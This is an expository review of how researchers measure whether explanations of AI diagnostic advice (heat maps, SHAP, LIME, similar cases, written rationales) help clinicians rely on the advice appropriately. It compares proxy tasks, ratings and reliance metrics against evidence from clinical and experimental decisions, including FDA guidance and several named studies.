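# Whether laboratory measures of explanation usefulness predict clinicians' reliance on AI diagnostic advice

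## AI diagnostic advice, its explanations and how they are tested

AI diagnostic advice is a suggestion from a computer program about what is wrong with a patient, which a clinician can accept or reject. Many such programs also display an explanation, meaning anything besides the suggestion that indicates why the program made it. Developers hope explanations will help clinicians follow good advice and reject bad advice. Testing this requires observing clinicians at work, which is slow and expensive, so researchers mostly judge explanations using artificial tasks, computed scores, expert grades and questionnaires. These measures may not predict what clinicians do, because a clinician can like or understand an explanation and still follow the wrong advice.

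A hospital doctor may have to use a chest X-ray to judge whether a patient's respiratory failure is caused by pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. An AI program might rate pneumonia as likely and overlay a heat map, which colours the regions of the X-ray that most affected the rating. Colour on a cloudy patch in the left lung gives the doctor some reason to accept the suggestion, while colour on the collarbones and spine is a reason to reject it, since pneumonia is a disease of the lungs. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes an experiment that presented cases like this to 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants, half of whom saw heat maps. For the misleading cases, the researchers deliberately built biased models. One model responded to signs of old age such as low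 bone density, and its heat maps coloured the bones, but some clinicians still diagnosed pneumonia in a patient who did not have it.

### Kinds of explanation

Heat maps are the usual form of explanation in medical imaging. A common method calculates how much a small change in each pixel would alter the program's output. Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues (2025), in *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, point out that a heat map shows where the important region is but not what about it mattered. For example, colour over the heart does not show whether its size, its outline or a pacemaker wire raised the rating.

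Programs that work from patient records more often show feature importance, a figure for how much each input, such as age or a blood test, contributed to the prediction. The two most common techniques are SHAP and LIME. SHAP divides the prediction among the inputs using a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff among players. LIME fits a simple model that approximates the complex one for cases close to the patient's. *Explainable AI in hospital clinical decision support systems* (Van Dort, Engelsma and colleagues, 2026) reviewed sixteen interview and focus-group studies of hospital staff, most of which concerned explanations of these types. The staff used the explanations mainly to check the program's output, and found SHAP plots hard to read.

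A third approach is to show similar cases. Nicolson and colleagues built a program that estimates the age of a foetus from an ultrasound image, so its output is a measurement rather than a diagnosis. The program compares parts of the new image with parts of its training images and shows the user the matching images beside the estimate. A sonographer reasons similarly when judging a foetus to be 30 weeks old because it looks like others of that age.

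Language models can also write a rationale that argues for the diagnosis from the patient's symptoms and test results. Written rationales are the easiest kind of explanation to read. But the model generates the rationale the same way it generates the diagnosis, and even a persuasive rationale may not describe the computation that produced the diagnosis.

### Trust, reliance and automation bias

Nicolson and colleagues distinguish trust from reliance. Trust is an attitude, the belief that the program will help a person reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person has something to lose. Reliance is a behaviour, the extent to which the program's advice changes what the person decides. Researchers usually measure trust by questionnaire, but they can observe reliance only in decisions. Trust influences reliance but does not fully determine it. A doctor may follow a program they distrust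 because they have no time to check its advice at the end of a night shift, or overrule one they trust because the patient has just mentioned something that is not in the record.

The distinction is older than medical AI. In *Trust in Automation*, Lee and See (2004) reviewed research on how people work with automatic systems and argued that trust guides reliance most when a system is too complex, or its situation too unpredictable, to understand completely. They wrote of misuse, when people rely on automation inappropriately, and disuse, when people reject its capabilities. Later writers mostly use the terms over-reliance and under-reliance. Lee and See also warned that treating reliance as all-or-nothing is a simplification, since people often rely on a system to some degree.

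Over-reliance is following wrong advice, under-reliance is rejecting right advice, and appropriate reliance is following advice only when it is right. These definitions suit a yes-or-no diagnosis, but every estimate has some error, so for estimates Nicolson and colleagues compare the program's accuracy with the person's. Suppose a foetus is 200 days old, a sonographer estimates 225 days and the program estimates 210. The program is closer, so relying on it is appropriate and ignoring it is under-reliance. They judge reliance by which of the two was more accurate, not by whether the final estimate improved.

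A clinician at the bedside does not know whether the AI's advice is right. An explanation can help only if it looks different when the advice is wrong, as when the colour on the X-ray falls on bone, and only if the clinician notices the difference and acts on it. An explanation that is equally convincing whether the advice is right or wrong leads the clinician to accept more of the advice, good and bad. When the program is usually right, this can look like an improvement because most of its advice is good.

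Much over-reliance stems from automation bias. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, traces the idea to aviation research and defines it as accepting automated recommendations while disregarding information that contradicts them. *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, divides the resulting errors into errors of commission (following incorrect advice) and errors of omission (failing to act because no prompt came). A radiologist who overlooks a nodule because the program did not mark it has made an error of omission. A single instance of over-reliance does not prove automation bias, because a clinician who weighs a good program's advice sensibly will still follow some incorrect advice.

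Written rationales may make matters worse, since fluent, assured prose can convey more confidence than the underlying output warrants. The review considers this concern plausible but found no study that had tested it directly.

### What regulators expect of the clinician

American law gives explanations a formal role. A 2016 act exempted some decision-support software from regulation as a medical device if it meets four conditions, and the FDA's non-binding guidance of January 2026 explains how the agency interprets them. The software must not analyse medical images or signals from diagnostic devices. It must work with medical information and support a professional's decision without replacing their judgement. Finally, it must enable the professional to "independently review the basis" for its recommendations, so that the professional does not rely primarily on them.

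The X-ray program does not meet the first condition, so it stays a regulated device whether or not it shows a heat map. A program that proposes possible diagnoses from symptoms, vital signs and laboratory values can qualify for the exemption if a clinician reviews and finalises the result. The exemption gives developers a commercial reason to offer clinicians something to review. FDA recommends providing a plain-language account of the method, a description of the data behind it, the results of validation studies, and a notice of missing or unexpected values for the patient, which is much more than a list of influential inputs.

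The fourth condition rests on the assumption that clinicians who can review the basis of a recommendation will do so and will catch its errors. FDA holds that software for urgent decisions cannot meet the condition, because clinicians are unlikely to have time for the review and automation bias grows under time pressure. According to a law firm's commentary, Covington's *5 key takeaways from FDA's revised clinical decision support (CDS) software guidance* (2026), the agency has left open which decisions count as time-critical. For other software, the condition is that the developer intends the program to let clinicians review the basis of its recommendations. FDA adds that developers may in some cases need usability testing to find out whether their design succeeds. Such a test is itself a laboratory measure, and passing it is weak evidence of safety if the test does not predict how clinicians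 treat wrong advice.

The division of responsibility is also in dispute. In August, the FDA (2026) published a discussion paper asking for comment on how to assess and monitor medical devices that use generative AI, the technology behind written rationales. Vaidya (2026) reported in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* that by October, groups representing health-care providers were lobbying the agency to hold technology companies responsible for the devices' safety and performance, arguing that the makers are best placed to evaluate them.

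### Three levels of testing

The standard classification of tests comes from *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017). It sorts tests by who takes part and how closely the task resembles the real one.

The cheapest tests involve no people. The researcher chooses a formal property that is supposed to make an explanation good, such as sparsity (using few factors), and computes the explanation's score on it. Doshi-Velez and Kim call this functionally-grounded evaluation.

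Human-grounded evaluation gives people, usually without medical training, a simplified task. They may choose the better of two explanations. In forward simulation, they see an input and an explanation and predict the program's answer, whether or not it is correct. In counterfactual simulation, they also see the answer and say how the input would have to change for the program to answer differently.

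In application-grounded evaluation, experts do the task the system was built for. For a diagnostic system, doctors diagnose patients with and without the explanations, and researchers look at the results, such as whether the doctors identify more errors. Doshi-Velez and Kim recommend using explanations written by human experts as a baseline for comparison.

*Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) uses "proxy task" to mean an artificial task that stands in for the real decision, such as guessing what the AI will answer. Such tasks belong roughly to the human-grounded level, although experts can do them too. Doshi-Velez and Kim had earlier used the same phrase for tests without any people, so the older literature is easy to misread.

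Researchers prefer the lower levels largely because those tests are cheaper and easier to run. Lay participants are easier to recruit than clinicians, who are few, busy and expensive. Even a study of lay people takes time, money and ethics board approval, which a machine-learning researcher may not be able to manage. Doshi-Velez and Kim add that tests without people suit methods that are still immature, and cases where experiments on people would be unethical.

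Patient safety also makes over-reliance harder to study on a ward. Researchers can observe over-reliance only when the program gives wrong advice. In a laboratory they can insert as much wrong advice as the design requires, but doing so on a ward would endanger patients. There they have to wait for the program's natural errors, and a program that errs in one case in twenty produces only about fifty errors in a thousand patients.

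Doshi-Velez and Kim thought computed scores were most appropriate once experiments with people had validated the kind of model in question, and they listed as an open problem which proxies suit which applications. They proposed filling in a large table with real tasks as rows, explanation methods as columns and performance on the real task in each cell, then looking for the factors that make a method work. They conceded that this would be expensive, since every cell requires a test in a real application, but those tests are needed to establish which cheaper ones can be trusted.

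Results may also fail to carry over because the proxy task of guessing the program's answer requires people to attend to the explanation, while people making a real decision can skim or ignore it. Buçinca and colleagues made this argument before running their own comparison, in which people judged the fat content of meals. Results on the proxy task did not predict results on the real one.

Even application-grounded evaluation, the highest level, can take place outside clinical practice. Doshi-Velez and Kim include an expert's work on a shortened or partial task in this level. The X-ray experiment qualifies as a vignette study, in which clinicians decided on prepared cases and no patient's treatment depended on the answer. Evidence from practice is scarce for medical AI as a whole. Lunde (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, searched trial registries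 and publications for every AI device that the FDA had cleared by early December 2025. Of the 1,357 devices, 34 were linked to a registered prospective trial, and 3 had been evaluated on outcomes that matter to patients, such as death or readmission.

### Three meanings of "predict"

The claim that a laboratory measure predicts reliance can mean three things. Prediction across clinicians means that the measure identifies which individuals rely more on the advice, or rely on it more appropriately. A hospital would want this to decide who needs training. Prediction across designs means that the measure identifies which explanation works better. A developer needs this to choose between a heat map and a display of similar cases. Prediction from laboratory to clinic means that a test result still holds when clinicians treat their own patients. A regulator who accepts laboratory evidence depends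 on this.

An explanation that does well on one test may not do well on another. For example, three radiologists might each read 20 cases with a heat map and 20 comparable cases with similar past images. After each set, they would rate the explanation's helpfulness from 1 to 5. The researcher would also count the cases in which they followed right advice or rejected wrong advice.

| Radiologist | Heat map: rating | Heat map: appropriate reliance | Similar cases: rating | Similar cases: appropriate reliance |
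|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 15 of 20 | 4 | 18 of 20 |
| B | 4 | 13 of 20 | 3 | 16 of 20 |
| C | 3 | 11 of 20 | 2 | 14 of 20 |
| Average | 4 | 13 of 20 | 3 | 16 of 20 |

Within either design, ranking the radiologists by how helpful they found the explanation gives the same order as ranking them by how appropriately they relied on the program. But all three rated the heat map higher than the similar cases, even though they relied on the program more appropriately with the similar cases. A developer who used the ratings to choose between the designs would therefore choose the wrong one. Pooling all six pairs of numbers gives a weak positive correlation of about 0.27, which hides both patterns.

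The opposite pattern is just as possible, with ratings identifying the better design on average but not which radiologists are likely to follow a bad suggestion. Neither pattern shows what would happen in the clinic. The similar cases had an advantage of three cases in twenty among people who had time to look at them. On a busy shift, the same radiologists might never open the images, and the advantage would disappear even though the numbers in the table were correct.

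## How reliance on advice is measured

To measure reliance, a researcher has to know what a clinician decided after seeing the advice and what the same clinician would have decided without it. Both common ways of finding out the latter have drawbacks.

### Sequential and concurrent designs

In a sequential design, the clinician decides alone, sees the AI's advice, and then decides again on the same case. The researcher compares the two decisions. Psychologists used this design, which they call a judge-advisor system, to study how people take advice from each other. Nicolson and colleagues used it in an ultrasound experiment. Sonographers first estimated the age of the foetus in 65 images without help, and at least a day later they repeated the task with the AI's estimates on the screen.

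In a concurrent design, the clinician sees the case and the advice together and decides once. The researcher needs a comparison group that decides without advice, or some cases on which the same clinicians receive none. The comparison shows how far advice shifts decisions on average, but not which clinicians changed their minds.

Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, give two reasons for caution about sequential experiments. First, people who have committed to an answer may anchor on it and revise it less than they otherwise would. Second, in many workplaces nobody makes an independent decision before the AI's output appears. For example, if a program marks suspicious regions as soon as an X-ray opens, the radiologist never forms an unaided opinion.

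Most research nevertheless uses the sequential design, because several of the measures below require a first decision. Raees and Papangelis's *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) reviewed 22 experiments that measured whether people relied on AI appropriately. Twenty used a sequential design and four used a concurrent one, including some that used both. Twenty of the 22 had lay participants, so clinicians have played little part in developing these measures.

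### Weight of advice

When the decision is a number, such as an age or a dose, the usual measure is the weight of advice. It is the fraction of the distance from the first estimate to the advice that the person moves:

weight of advice = (final − initial) / (advice − initial)

Suppose a sonographer first estimates that a foetus is 200 days old, the program advises 220, and the sonographer settles on 213. The estimate moved 13 days across the 20-day gap between the first estimate and the advice, so the weight of advice is 13/20, or 0.65. A value of 0 means the estimate did not change, and 1 means it matched the advice exactly. A negative value means the estimate moved away from the advice, and a value above 1 means it went past the advice.

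The same formula works for treatment decisions. Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2024), in *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI*, applied it to drug dosing by 19 intensive-care physicians in a simulation suite. The physicians wore eye-tracking glasses while they chose doses of intravenous fluid and of a drug that raises blood pressure, saw an AI recommendation, and then confirmed or changed their doses. They made an average of 962 fixations on the AI screen when the recommendation was unsafe and 704 when it was safe. But the number of fixations was not clearly related to how far they moved towards the advice. Counting fixations is therefore a doubtful substitute for measuring reliance, although a study of 19 people could easily miss a modest relation.

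The formula is unreliable when the first estimate is close to the advice. If the sonographer starts at 219 days, sees advice of 220 and settles on 222, the weight of advice is 3/1, or 3. A change of three days, which might only reflect a second look at a blurry image, is scored as very heavy reliance. One such value can also distort an average. Nine cases with a weight of 0.4 and one with a weight of 3 average 0.66, although the sonographer moved less than halfway to the advice in nine of the ten cases. If the first estimate equals the advice, the denominator is zero and the measure is undefined.

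Researchers deal with this by excluding cases where the gap is small. Nicolson and colleagues, whose program gives its answers as two-week ranges, reason that a person within a week of its estimate already agrees with it. A one-week cut-off would remove the 219-day case. The average would then describe only cases in which the person and the program initially disagreed.

Weight of advice does not measure whether following the advice made an estimate more accurate. The sonographer who moved from 200 to 213 days has a weight of 0.65 whether the true age is 200 or 220. An average weight of 0.5 could come from someone who splits the difference every time, or from someone who adopts the advice fully in half the cases and ignores it in the rest. Only the second person could be separating good advice from bad. The formula also counts the whole change as an effect of the advice, but people who judge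 the same image twice may give different answers without any advice. A control group that makes both estimates unaided would show how much of the change is noise.

### Adherence, overriding and switching

For yes-or-no diagnoses, researchers measure reliance by counting cases, because a clinician's answer cannot move partway toward the AI's. Adherence is the share of cases in which the final decision matches the AI's suggestion, and overriding is the share in which it does not. Switching is the share in which the clinician changes their initial decision after seeing the advice. Only a sequential design, which records a decision before and after the advice, can measure switching.

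Adherence does not prove reliance, because a doctor and a program can agree by coincidence. Suppose each diagnoses pneumonia correctly in 80% of cases, and their errors are unrelated. Both are right in 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of cases. Both are wrong in 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%, and they give the same wrong answer because there are only two possible answers. They therefore agree in 68% of cases even if the doctor has never seen the program's output. In practice, some X-rays are hard for everyone, so errors overlap and coincidental agreement can be higher. Nicolson and colleagues checked this directly and found that 35% of the sonographers' estimates fell within the program's range before the sonographers had seen it.

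The switching rate avoids this problem because it takes the doctor's initial diagnosis into account. But a switch from a wrong diagnosis to a right one raises the rate just as much as a switch from a right diagnosis to a wrong one.

### Separate rates for right and wrong advice

*Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) proposed measuring appropriate reliance with two rates, both of which require the person to make a decision before seeing the advice. Relative AI reliance is the share of cases in which the person switched to the right answer, out of those where they were wrong at first and the advice was right. Relative self-reliance is the share in which the person kept the right answer, out of those where they were right at first and the advice was wrong. Perfect reliance would score 100% on both.

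Cases in which the first decision already matches the advice do not count towards either rate. If a doctor diagnoses pneumonia, the program gives the same diagnosis and the doctor keeps it, nobody can tell whether the advice had any influence. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) applies the same rule. Raees and Papangelis describe an older method that compares only the advice, the final decision and the truth. That method counts a doctor as over-relying if both the doctor and the program miss a case of pneumonia, even if the doctor would have missed it without the advice. Schemmer and colleagues consider it ethically important to distinguish errors caused by the advice from errors the doctor lacked the skill to avoid.

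The earlier example shows what the two rates add. In 100 cases, the doctor and the program disagree in 32. The program is right in 16 of these and the doctor in the other 16. Suppose two doctors with this record both switch in 16 cases, but not in the same ones:

| | Doctor 1 | Doctor 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Switches to right advice | 12 of 16 | 8 of 16 |
| Switches to wrong advice | 4 of 16 | 8 of 16 |
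| Adherence | 84% | 84% |
| Relative AI reliance | 75% | 50% |
| Relative self-reliance | 75% | 50% |
| Correct final diagnoses | 88% | 80% |

Adherence and switching are identical for the two doctors, but only Doctor 1 can partly tell right advice from wrong. As a result, Doctor 1 gains eight correct diagnoses, while Doctor 2 ends up no more accurate than before.

Schemmer and colleagues tried their measure on 200 crowd workers, who judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. Each person classified 16 reviews, saw the AI's verdict on each, and could then change their answer. For half of the participants, the AI also highlighted the words that had influenced its verdict. Relative AI reliance was 29.6% without the highlighting and 38.9% with it, a difference at the edge of statistical significance. Relative self-reliance was 71.9% without it and 69.5% with it, a difference that could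 easily be due to chance. The highlighting seems to have reduced under-reliance without noticeably increasing over-reliance.

The two rates can also move in opposite directions. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), people who saw examples as explanations had higher relative AI reliance than people who saw feature-based explanations, meaning they were more willing to accept correction. They also had lower relative self-reliance than people who saw no explanation, meaning they were easier to mislead. Whether examples are an improvement depends on how often the AI is wrong and how much harm each kind of error does.

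In practice, these rates are calculated from few cases. If a doctor is right 95% of the time and works with a program that is right 80% of the time, the doctor would be wrong while the program is right in only about 4 cases per 100. Estimating that doctor's relative AI reliance with any precision would take hundreds of cases.

### Appropriate reliance on estimates

For numerical estimates, Nicolson and colleagues count a person as relying on the program if the person's final estimate is closer to the program's than their unaided estimate was. They consider this reliance appropriate when the program's estimate was closer to the truth than the unaided one.

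This scoring can count an improved estimate as over-reliance when the person and the program err in opposite directions. Suppose the true age is 200 days, the sonographer first says 205, and the program says 190. If the sonographer then settles on 200, the final estimate is exactly right, but the case counts as over-reliance because the sonographer moved towards the program, which was off by 10 days rather than 5. The score also does not depend on the size of the change, so shifting one day towards a better estimate counts as appropriate reliance, just as adopting it completely does. The weight of advice measures the size of the change, so it is useful to report both.

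### Better scores without better judgement

Many experiments report only how often people's final decisions were correct. When the program is usually right, that figure can rise even if people get no better at telling right advice from wrong, an ability researchers call discrimination.

Schoeffer and colleagues give the example of a program that is right 70% of the time. Someone who cannot tell its right advice from its wrong advice and follows half of it will be right in 50% of cases on average. If the same person follows 90% of the advice, still without telling right from wrong, accuracy rises to 66%. They also imagine two explanations that each raise accuracy from 50% to 60%. With the first, people follow only 30% of the advice, all of it right, and catch every error the program makes. With the second, they follow 90% of the advice, and every override is a mistake. An experiment that recorded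 only accuracy would show no difference between the two explanations.

*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) similarly separates the loss caused by following advice too often or too rarely from the loss caused by failing to tell cases apart. It does this by comparing people with an ideal decision-maker who faces the same task. The two losses have different remedies. Telling people how accurate the program is might correct how often they follow its advice, but would not help them recognise which suggestions are wrong.

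*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, November 2026) reports an experiment that found a rising score of this kind. It tested multi-modal advice, which combines different kinds of data. The participants were 240 adults in Germany and Austria with experience of buying or evaluating used cars, not clinicians, and the researchers excluded professional dealers and appraisers. In a concurrent design, each participant judged whether the asking prices of 16 cars were reasonable or too high, using photographs, technical specifications and a language model's advice, which was right 75% of the time. Some participants saw only the model's overall verdict, while others also saw a written explanation, separate verdicts based on the photographs and the specifications, or both.

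The researchers measured appropriate reliance overall by the share of final decisions that were correct. This share rose from 61.8% among people who saw only the overall verdict to 66.9% among those who saw everything. People followed right advice 69.9% of the time without written explanations and 74.6% of the time with them. The rate of overriding wrong advice did not improve (40.0% without explanations and 37.7% with them). Because three quarters of the advice was right, the extra adherence was enough to raise the overall score by about three points.

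The gap between how often people followed right advice and wrong advice widened slightly, from 9.9 to 12.3 percentage points, but a change of that size could easily be chance. Each participant saw only four pieces of wrong advice, so the experiment cannot rule out a small improvement in telling right advice from wrong. It is clearer that people were poor at deciding when to override the advice, since all four groups scored below the 75% they would have achieved by accepting every verdict.

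Showing the separate verdicts led people to follow right advice more often (74.7% of the time, up from 69.8%) but to override wrong advice less often (35.8%, down from 41.9%). The effect came from cars for which the photograph-based and specification-based verdicts agreed. People took the agreement as confirmation, although the researchers had chosen the cars so that the overall verdict was no more accurate when the two agreed. If half of the advice had been wrong, the same changes in behaviour would have slightly lowered the overall score.

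A diagnostic program that combines a scan with a patient's record could present its findings in the same way. It is unknown whether agreement between the findings would also sway doctors, since they might have better reasons than a car buyer to question one of them.

### Influence without acceptance

All of these measures record whether people accept, reject or move towards advice, but clinicians can also use advice as a prompt to think again. HealthITAnalytics' *AI May Improve Clinician Decision-Making Within ICUs* reported on a 2023 study in which 24 intensive-care clinicians thought aloud while using an AI tool for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The clinicians responded in four ways: some ignored the advice, some relied on it, some considered it alongside other information, and some negotiated with it.

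Some of the same researchers have since tested how this affects the quality of decisions. Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, gave 228 American critical-care physicians up to six difficult written cases based on real patients. The decisions concerned treatment, not diagnosis. For each case, the physicians chose among 14 to 16 plans that combined different amounts of fluid with different uses of drugs to raise blood pressure. Five experienced specialists had rated every plan beforehand without seeing the AI's output, and each case's highest-rated plans counted as optimal.

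Each physician saw one form of advice: a single recommended treatment, a few options to consider, or a few options to avoid. On one randomly chosen case they saw no advice, which gave the researchers unaided decisions for comparison. The researchers also estimated how often physicians' choices would have been optimal if they had always followed the advice.

| Advice | Optimal choices | Estimate if always followed |
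|---|---|---|
| None | 47.1% | – |
| Recommended treatment | 56.3% | 31.8% |
| Options to consider | 47.9% | 31.2% |
| Options to avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% |

Physicians who saw a plain recommendation chose well in 56.3% of cases, far more than if they had always followed it. Most of that difference reflects their own competence, since physicians chose well in 47.1% of cases without help. Comparing those two percentages is fairer, and the difference between them was not statistically significant. The experiment therefore does not establish that the recommendations improved care, but it does show that physicians didn't simply follow advice that was often poor.

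When a recommendation was poor, physicians tended to choose a neighbouring plan rather than simply reject the advice. A neighbouring plan matched the recommendation on fluid or on drugs and differed by one step on the other. Physicians chose such plans in 38.8% of these cases, compared with 25.5% among unaided physicians. When the recommendation was good, they chose neighbouring plans less often than unaided physicians did. The contrast between the two patterns was statistically significant, although the increase after poor advice was not significant on its own. After poor advice, neighbouring plans were much more likely to be optimal than plans further away. Sivaraman and colleagues call this behaviour advice adaptation.

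A count of adherence would record every neighbouring plan as an override, as if the advice had had no effect. Neither of Schemmer and colleagues' rates would count some of the most valuable cases, in which the physician's first plan and the AI's plan are both poor but the physician then arrives at a good one. Schemmer and colleagues exclude these cases deliberately because they consider them collaboration instead of reliance.

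The evidence for how adaptation happens is weaker. The physicians did not record a plan before seeing the advice, so the researchers inferred adaptation by comparing groups of decisions and could not observe any individual physician changing a plan. Seven participants wrote that the advice had made them think harder about the patient or reassess the case. One of them reported spending more time on the patient because it felt as though someone was watching and judging the decision. If that physician had reconsidered the case and kept the original plan, neither switching nor a change in dose would have revealed the advice's influence.

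## Proxy tasks: predicting what the AI will answer

In one widely used proxy task, people guess what a program will output. Someone who understands how a program works should be able to predict its answers, so if an explanation improves people's guesses, they have probably learned something about the program from it. Researchers call a program simulatable when people can guess its outputs well. They score guesses only on whether they match the program's output, so a doctor who correctly guesses that a program will miss a case of pneumonia earns a point.

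### Forward simulation

In forward simulation as Doshi-Velez and Kim proposed it, people predict the AI's output for a case while looking at the explanation of that output. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, point out that the explanation often reveals the output. A LIME display, for example, can include the probability that the AI assigned. A written rationale that lists the signs of pneumonia would make the output just as easy to guess.

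To avoid this, Hase and Bansal explained one set of cases and asked for guesses about another. Participants first studied 16 examples with the program's outputs but no explanations, then guessed its outputs for 16 or 32 new cases. Next they studied the same 16 examples with explanations and guessed again for the same new cases. The score was the change in accuracy between the two rounds, which measures what the explanations added, although a second look at the examples may also have helped.

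People can also predict a program's answers well without understanding the program, by working out the right answer and assuming the program will find it too. If a program diagnoses 90 of 100 X-rays correctly, an excellent radiologist who ignores the explanations could predict 90 of its answers. Hase and Bansal prevented this by choosing cases so that the program got half of them wrong, which meant that someone who always gave the right answer would predict the program correctly only 50% of the time.

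### Counterfactual simulation

Doshi-Velez and Kim's version of counterfactual simulation asks people what change to a case would change the AI's output. Hase and Bansal instead edited the case themselves, showed people the original output with its explanation, and asked them to guess the output for the edited case. Their method is easier to use on a large scale.

One of their cases was a film review that began "Pretty much sucks" but said the film had a funny moment or two. The program had classified the review as positive. The edited version replaced the insult with a similar one and kept the mention of a funny moment. LIME's explanation gave "funny" and "moment" the most positive weight, which correctly suggested that the program would classify the edited version as positive too.

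*A Sim2Real Approach for Identifying Task-Relevant Properties in Interpretable Machine Learning* (2024) describes a simpler form, in which one fact about a case changes and the person predicts whether the output would fall. A medical version might ask whether a program's pneumonia rating would fall if the patient had no fever. The answers to such questions are close to what a clinician needs to know when doubting a suggestion. If the rating would stay high without any signs of pneumonia, it must depend on something else.

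### What a good score shows

Hase and Bansal tested five kinds of explanation on 32 undergraduates, who guessed the outputs of programs that classified film reviews or predicted people's incomes. LIME raised accuracy by about 11 percentage points on the income data. Explanations that showed a similar known case raised accuracy by about 10 points in counterfactual simulation but gave no clear benefit in forward simulation. The estimates were imprecise, but they suggest even two simulation tasks can favour different explanations.

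A high score is also weaker evidence of understanding than it seems. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (Baer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), lay people guessed how a simulated AI would sort abstract curves. Its rule was to sort each curve by whether one section contained a peak or a valley, and a heat map marked that section. Of the 51 people who saw fully accurate heat maps, 23 guessed at least 80% of the answers correctly, but only 12 of those 23 could name the rule. Nine described a different rule, and two reported no pattern. Some may have understood the rule but struggled to put it into words, since the curves had no familiar meaning.

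Baer and colleagues regard successful prediction as a minimal requirement, arguing that explanations that cannot help people predict an AI's answers in a controlled setting are unlikely to improve decisions in practice. This may be too strict for diagnosis, where the clinician already sees the output and has to judge whether it is right. A doctor who could not have guessed the program's answer can still spot an error when a heat map highlights the collarbones. A good prediction score also does not guarantee sound judgement, since a doctor could learn exactly when a program reports pneumonia without learning when it is wrong.

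### Language models as guessers

To save time and money, researchers also use language models to predict the AI's answers. *WeNLEX* (2026) does this to evaluate written explanations of chest X-ray classifications. It gives CheXagent, a model that processes images and text, an explanation with or without the X-ray, and asks whether a finding is present according to the explanation. The explanation scores well if CheXagent's answer matches the classifier's. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (2023) checked its language-model predictors against human ones, but any agreement between them is not evidence about clinicians' decisions.

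A language model can do well on such a test without using the explanation. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) asked language models to guess how other programs would classify texts, again with the programs wrong in half the cases. On several datasets, the models matched more than 70% of the outputs when given only the task and the category names. Always choosing the correct category would have matched only 50%, so the models must have matched at least 40% of the programs' errors. Adding explanations changed few of their guesses.

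Poché and colleagues also tried replacing the category names with labels such as "Class 1", so that the models could not classify the texts themselves. With these labels, the explanations that scored best only revealed the hidden category name and contained no information about how the program worked.

The score also depends on which model is predicting the answer. In *Would this change your answer?* (2026), explanations from specially trained models raised the scores of weak predicting models but lowered those of strong ones. The explanations contained confident, specific claims about what would change the output, and these claims were often wrong.

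### The food experiments

Buçinca and colleagues compared a proxy task with a real decision in two online experiments that used the same 24 photographs of meals. The question was whether fat made up at least a given percentage of the nutrients on the plate. They simulated the AI and made it wrong for six photographs.

Participants who received explanations saw one kind for half of the photographs and another kind for the rest. One kind showed four meals that the AI treated as similar, and the other listed the ingredients that it had recognised. Either could reveal an error. For example, one list included avocados and bacon when the plate held apples and beets. In another case, people could compare the plate with the four meals and discover that the AI had mistaken churros with chocolate for sweet potato fries with barbecue sauce.

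In the proxy task, 183 people saw each photograph, the true fat content and an explanation, and guessed the AI's decision. In the real task, a different group of 102 people judged the fat content themselves. Of these, 65 saw the AI's recommendations with explanations, 19 saw recommendations alone and 18 had no AI.

| | Similar examples | Ingredient lists |
|---|---|---|
| **Proxy task** | | |
| AI's answers guessed correctly | 64% | 64% |
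| The same, when the explanation was wrong | 40% | 41% |
| Trust, from 1 to 5 | 3.55 | 3.40 |
| Share preferring this design | 62% | 38% |
| **Real decision** | | |
| Correct after right advice | 78% | 81% |
| Correct after wrong advice | 63% | 48% |
| Trust, from 1 to 5 | 3.44 | 3.68 |
| Share preferring this design | 37% | 63% |

The prediction scores did not favor either design, and overall accuracy in the real task did not differ significantly between them. But people followed wrong advice 37% of the time with examples and 52% of the time with ingredient lists, based on their error rates when the advice was wrong, since there were only two possible answers. They accepted right advice at similar rates with both designs, so the examples helped them tell good advice from bad.

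The tied prediction scores are weak evidence against forward simulation in general, because this version of the test was not very sensitive. Participants knew the true fat content and the AI was right 75% of the time, so anyone who always guessed that it would be right would have scored 75%. Participants scored lower than that with both designs. Hase and Bansal recommend including a round without explanations and balancing right and wrong outputs, but the experiment did neither. A better-constructed test might have shown a difference between the two designs.

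Explanations as a whole did seem to help. People who saw them were right 74% of the time, compared with 68% for those who saw only recommendations and 46% for those without AI. But accepting every recommendation would have made them right 75% of the time. The published results also do not separate right from wrong advice for the group that saw only recommendations, so they do not show whether either design reduced over-reliance compared with showing no explanation.

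### Ratings from the proxy task and the real task

People who guessed the AI's answers trusted it more when it showed examples, but people who made the decision trusted it more when it listed ingredients. Buçinca and colleagues repeated both experiments and got the same main results.

A developer who had relied on ratings from the real task would have chosen the ingredient lists, even though the examples later protected people better against wrong advice. Ratings from the proxy task would have led to the better design, despite that task being less realistic.

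This does not show that proxy-task ratings predict reliance well. With only two designs, a rating unrelated to performance would still favour the better one half the time. The difference in trust on the proxy task was also only 0.15 points on a five-point scale. Because different people did the two tasks, the experiments cannot show whether those who guessed well or preferred the examples would also have relied on the AI more appropriately.

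Another result from the proxy task makes the match look more like coincidence. After each photograph, participants said whether the AI had used appropriate examples or ingredients. They called wrong explanations appropriate 47% of the time for examples and 50% for ingredients, a difference that could easily be due to chance. If they had preferred the examples because mistakes were easier to see in them, the difference should have been larger.

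The experiments support the narrower conclusion that people can give opposite opinions of the same two designs depending on the task. A rating of an explanation is therefore hard to interpret without knowing what task the raters were doing.

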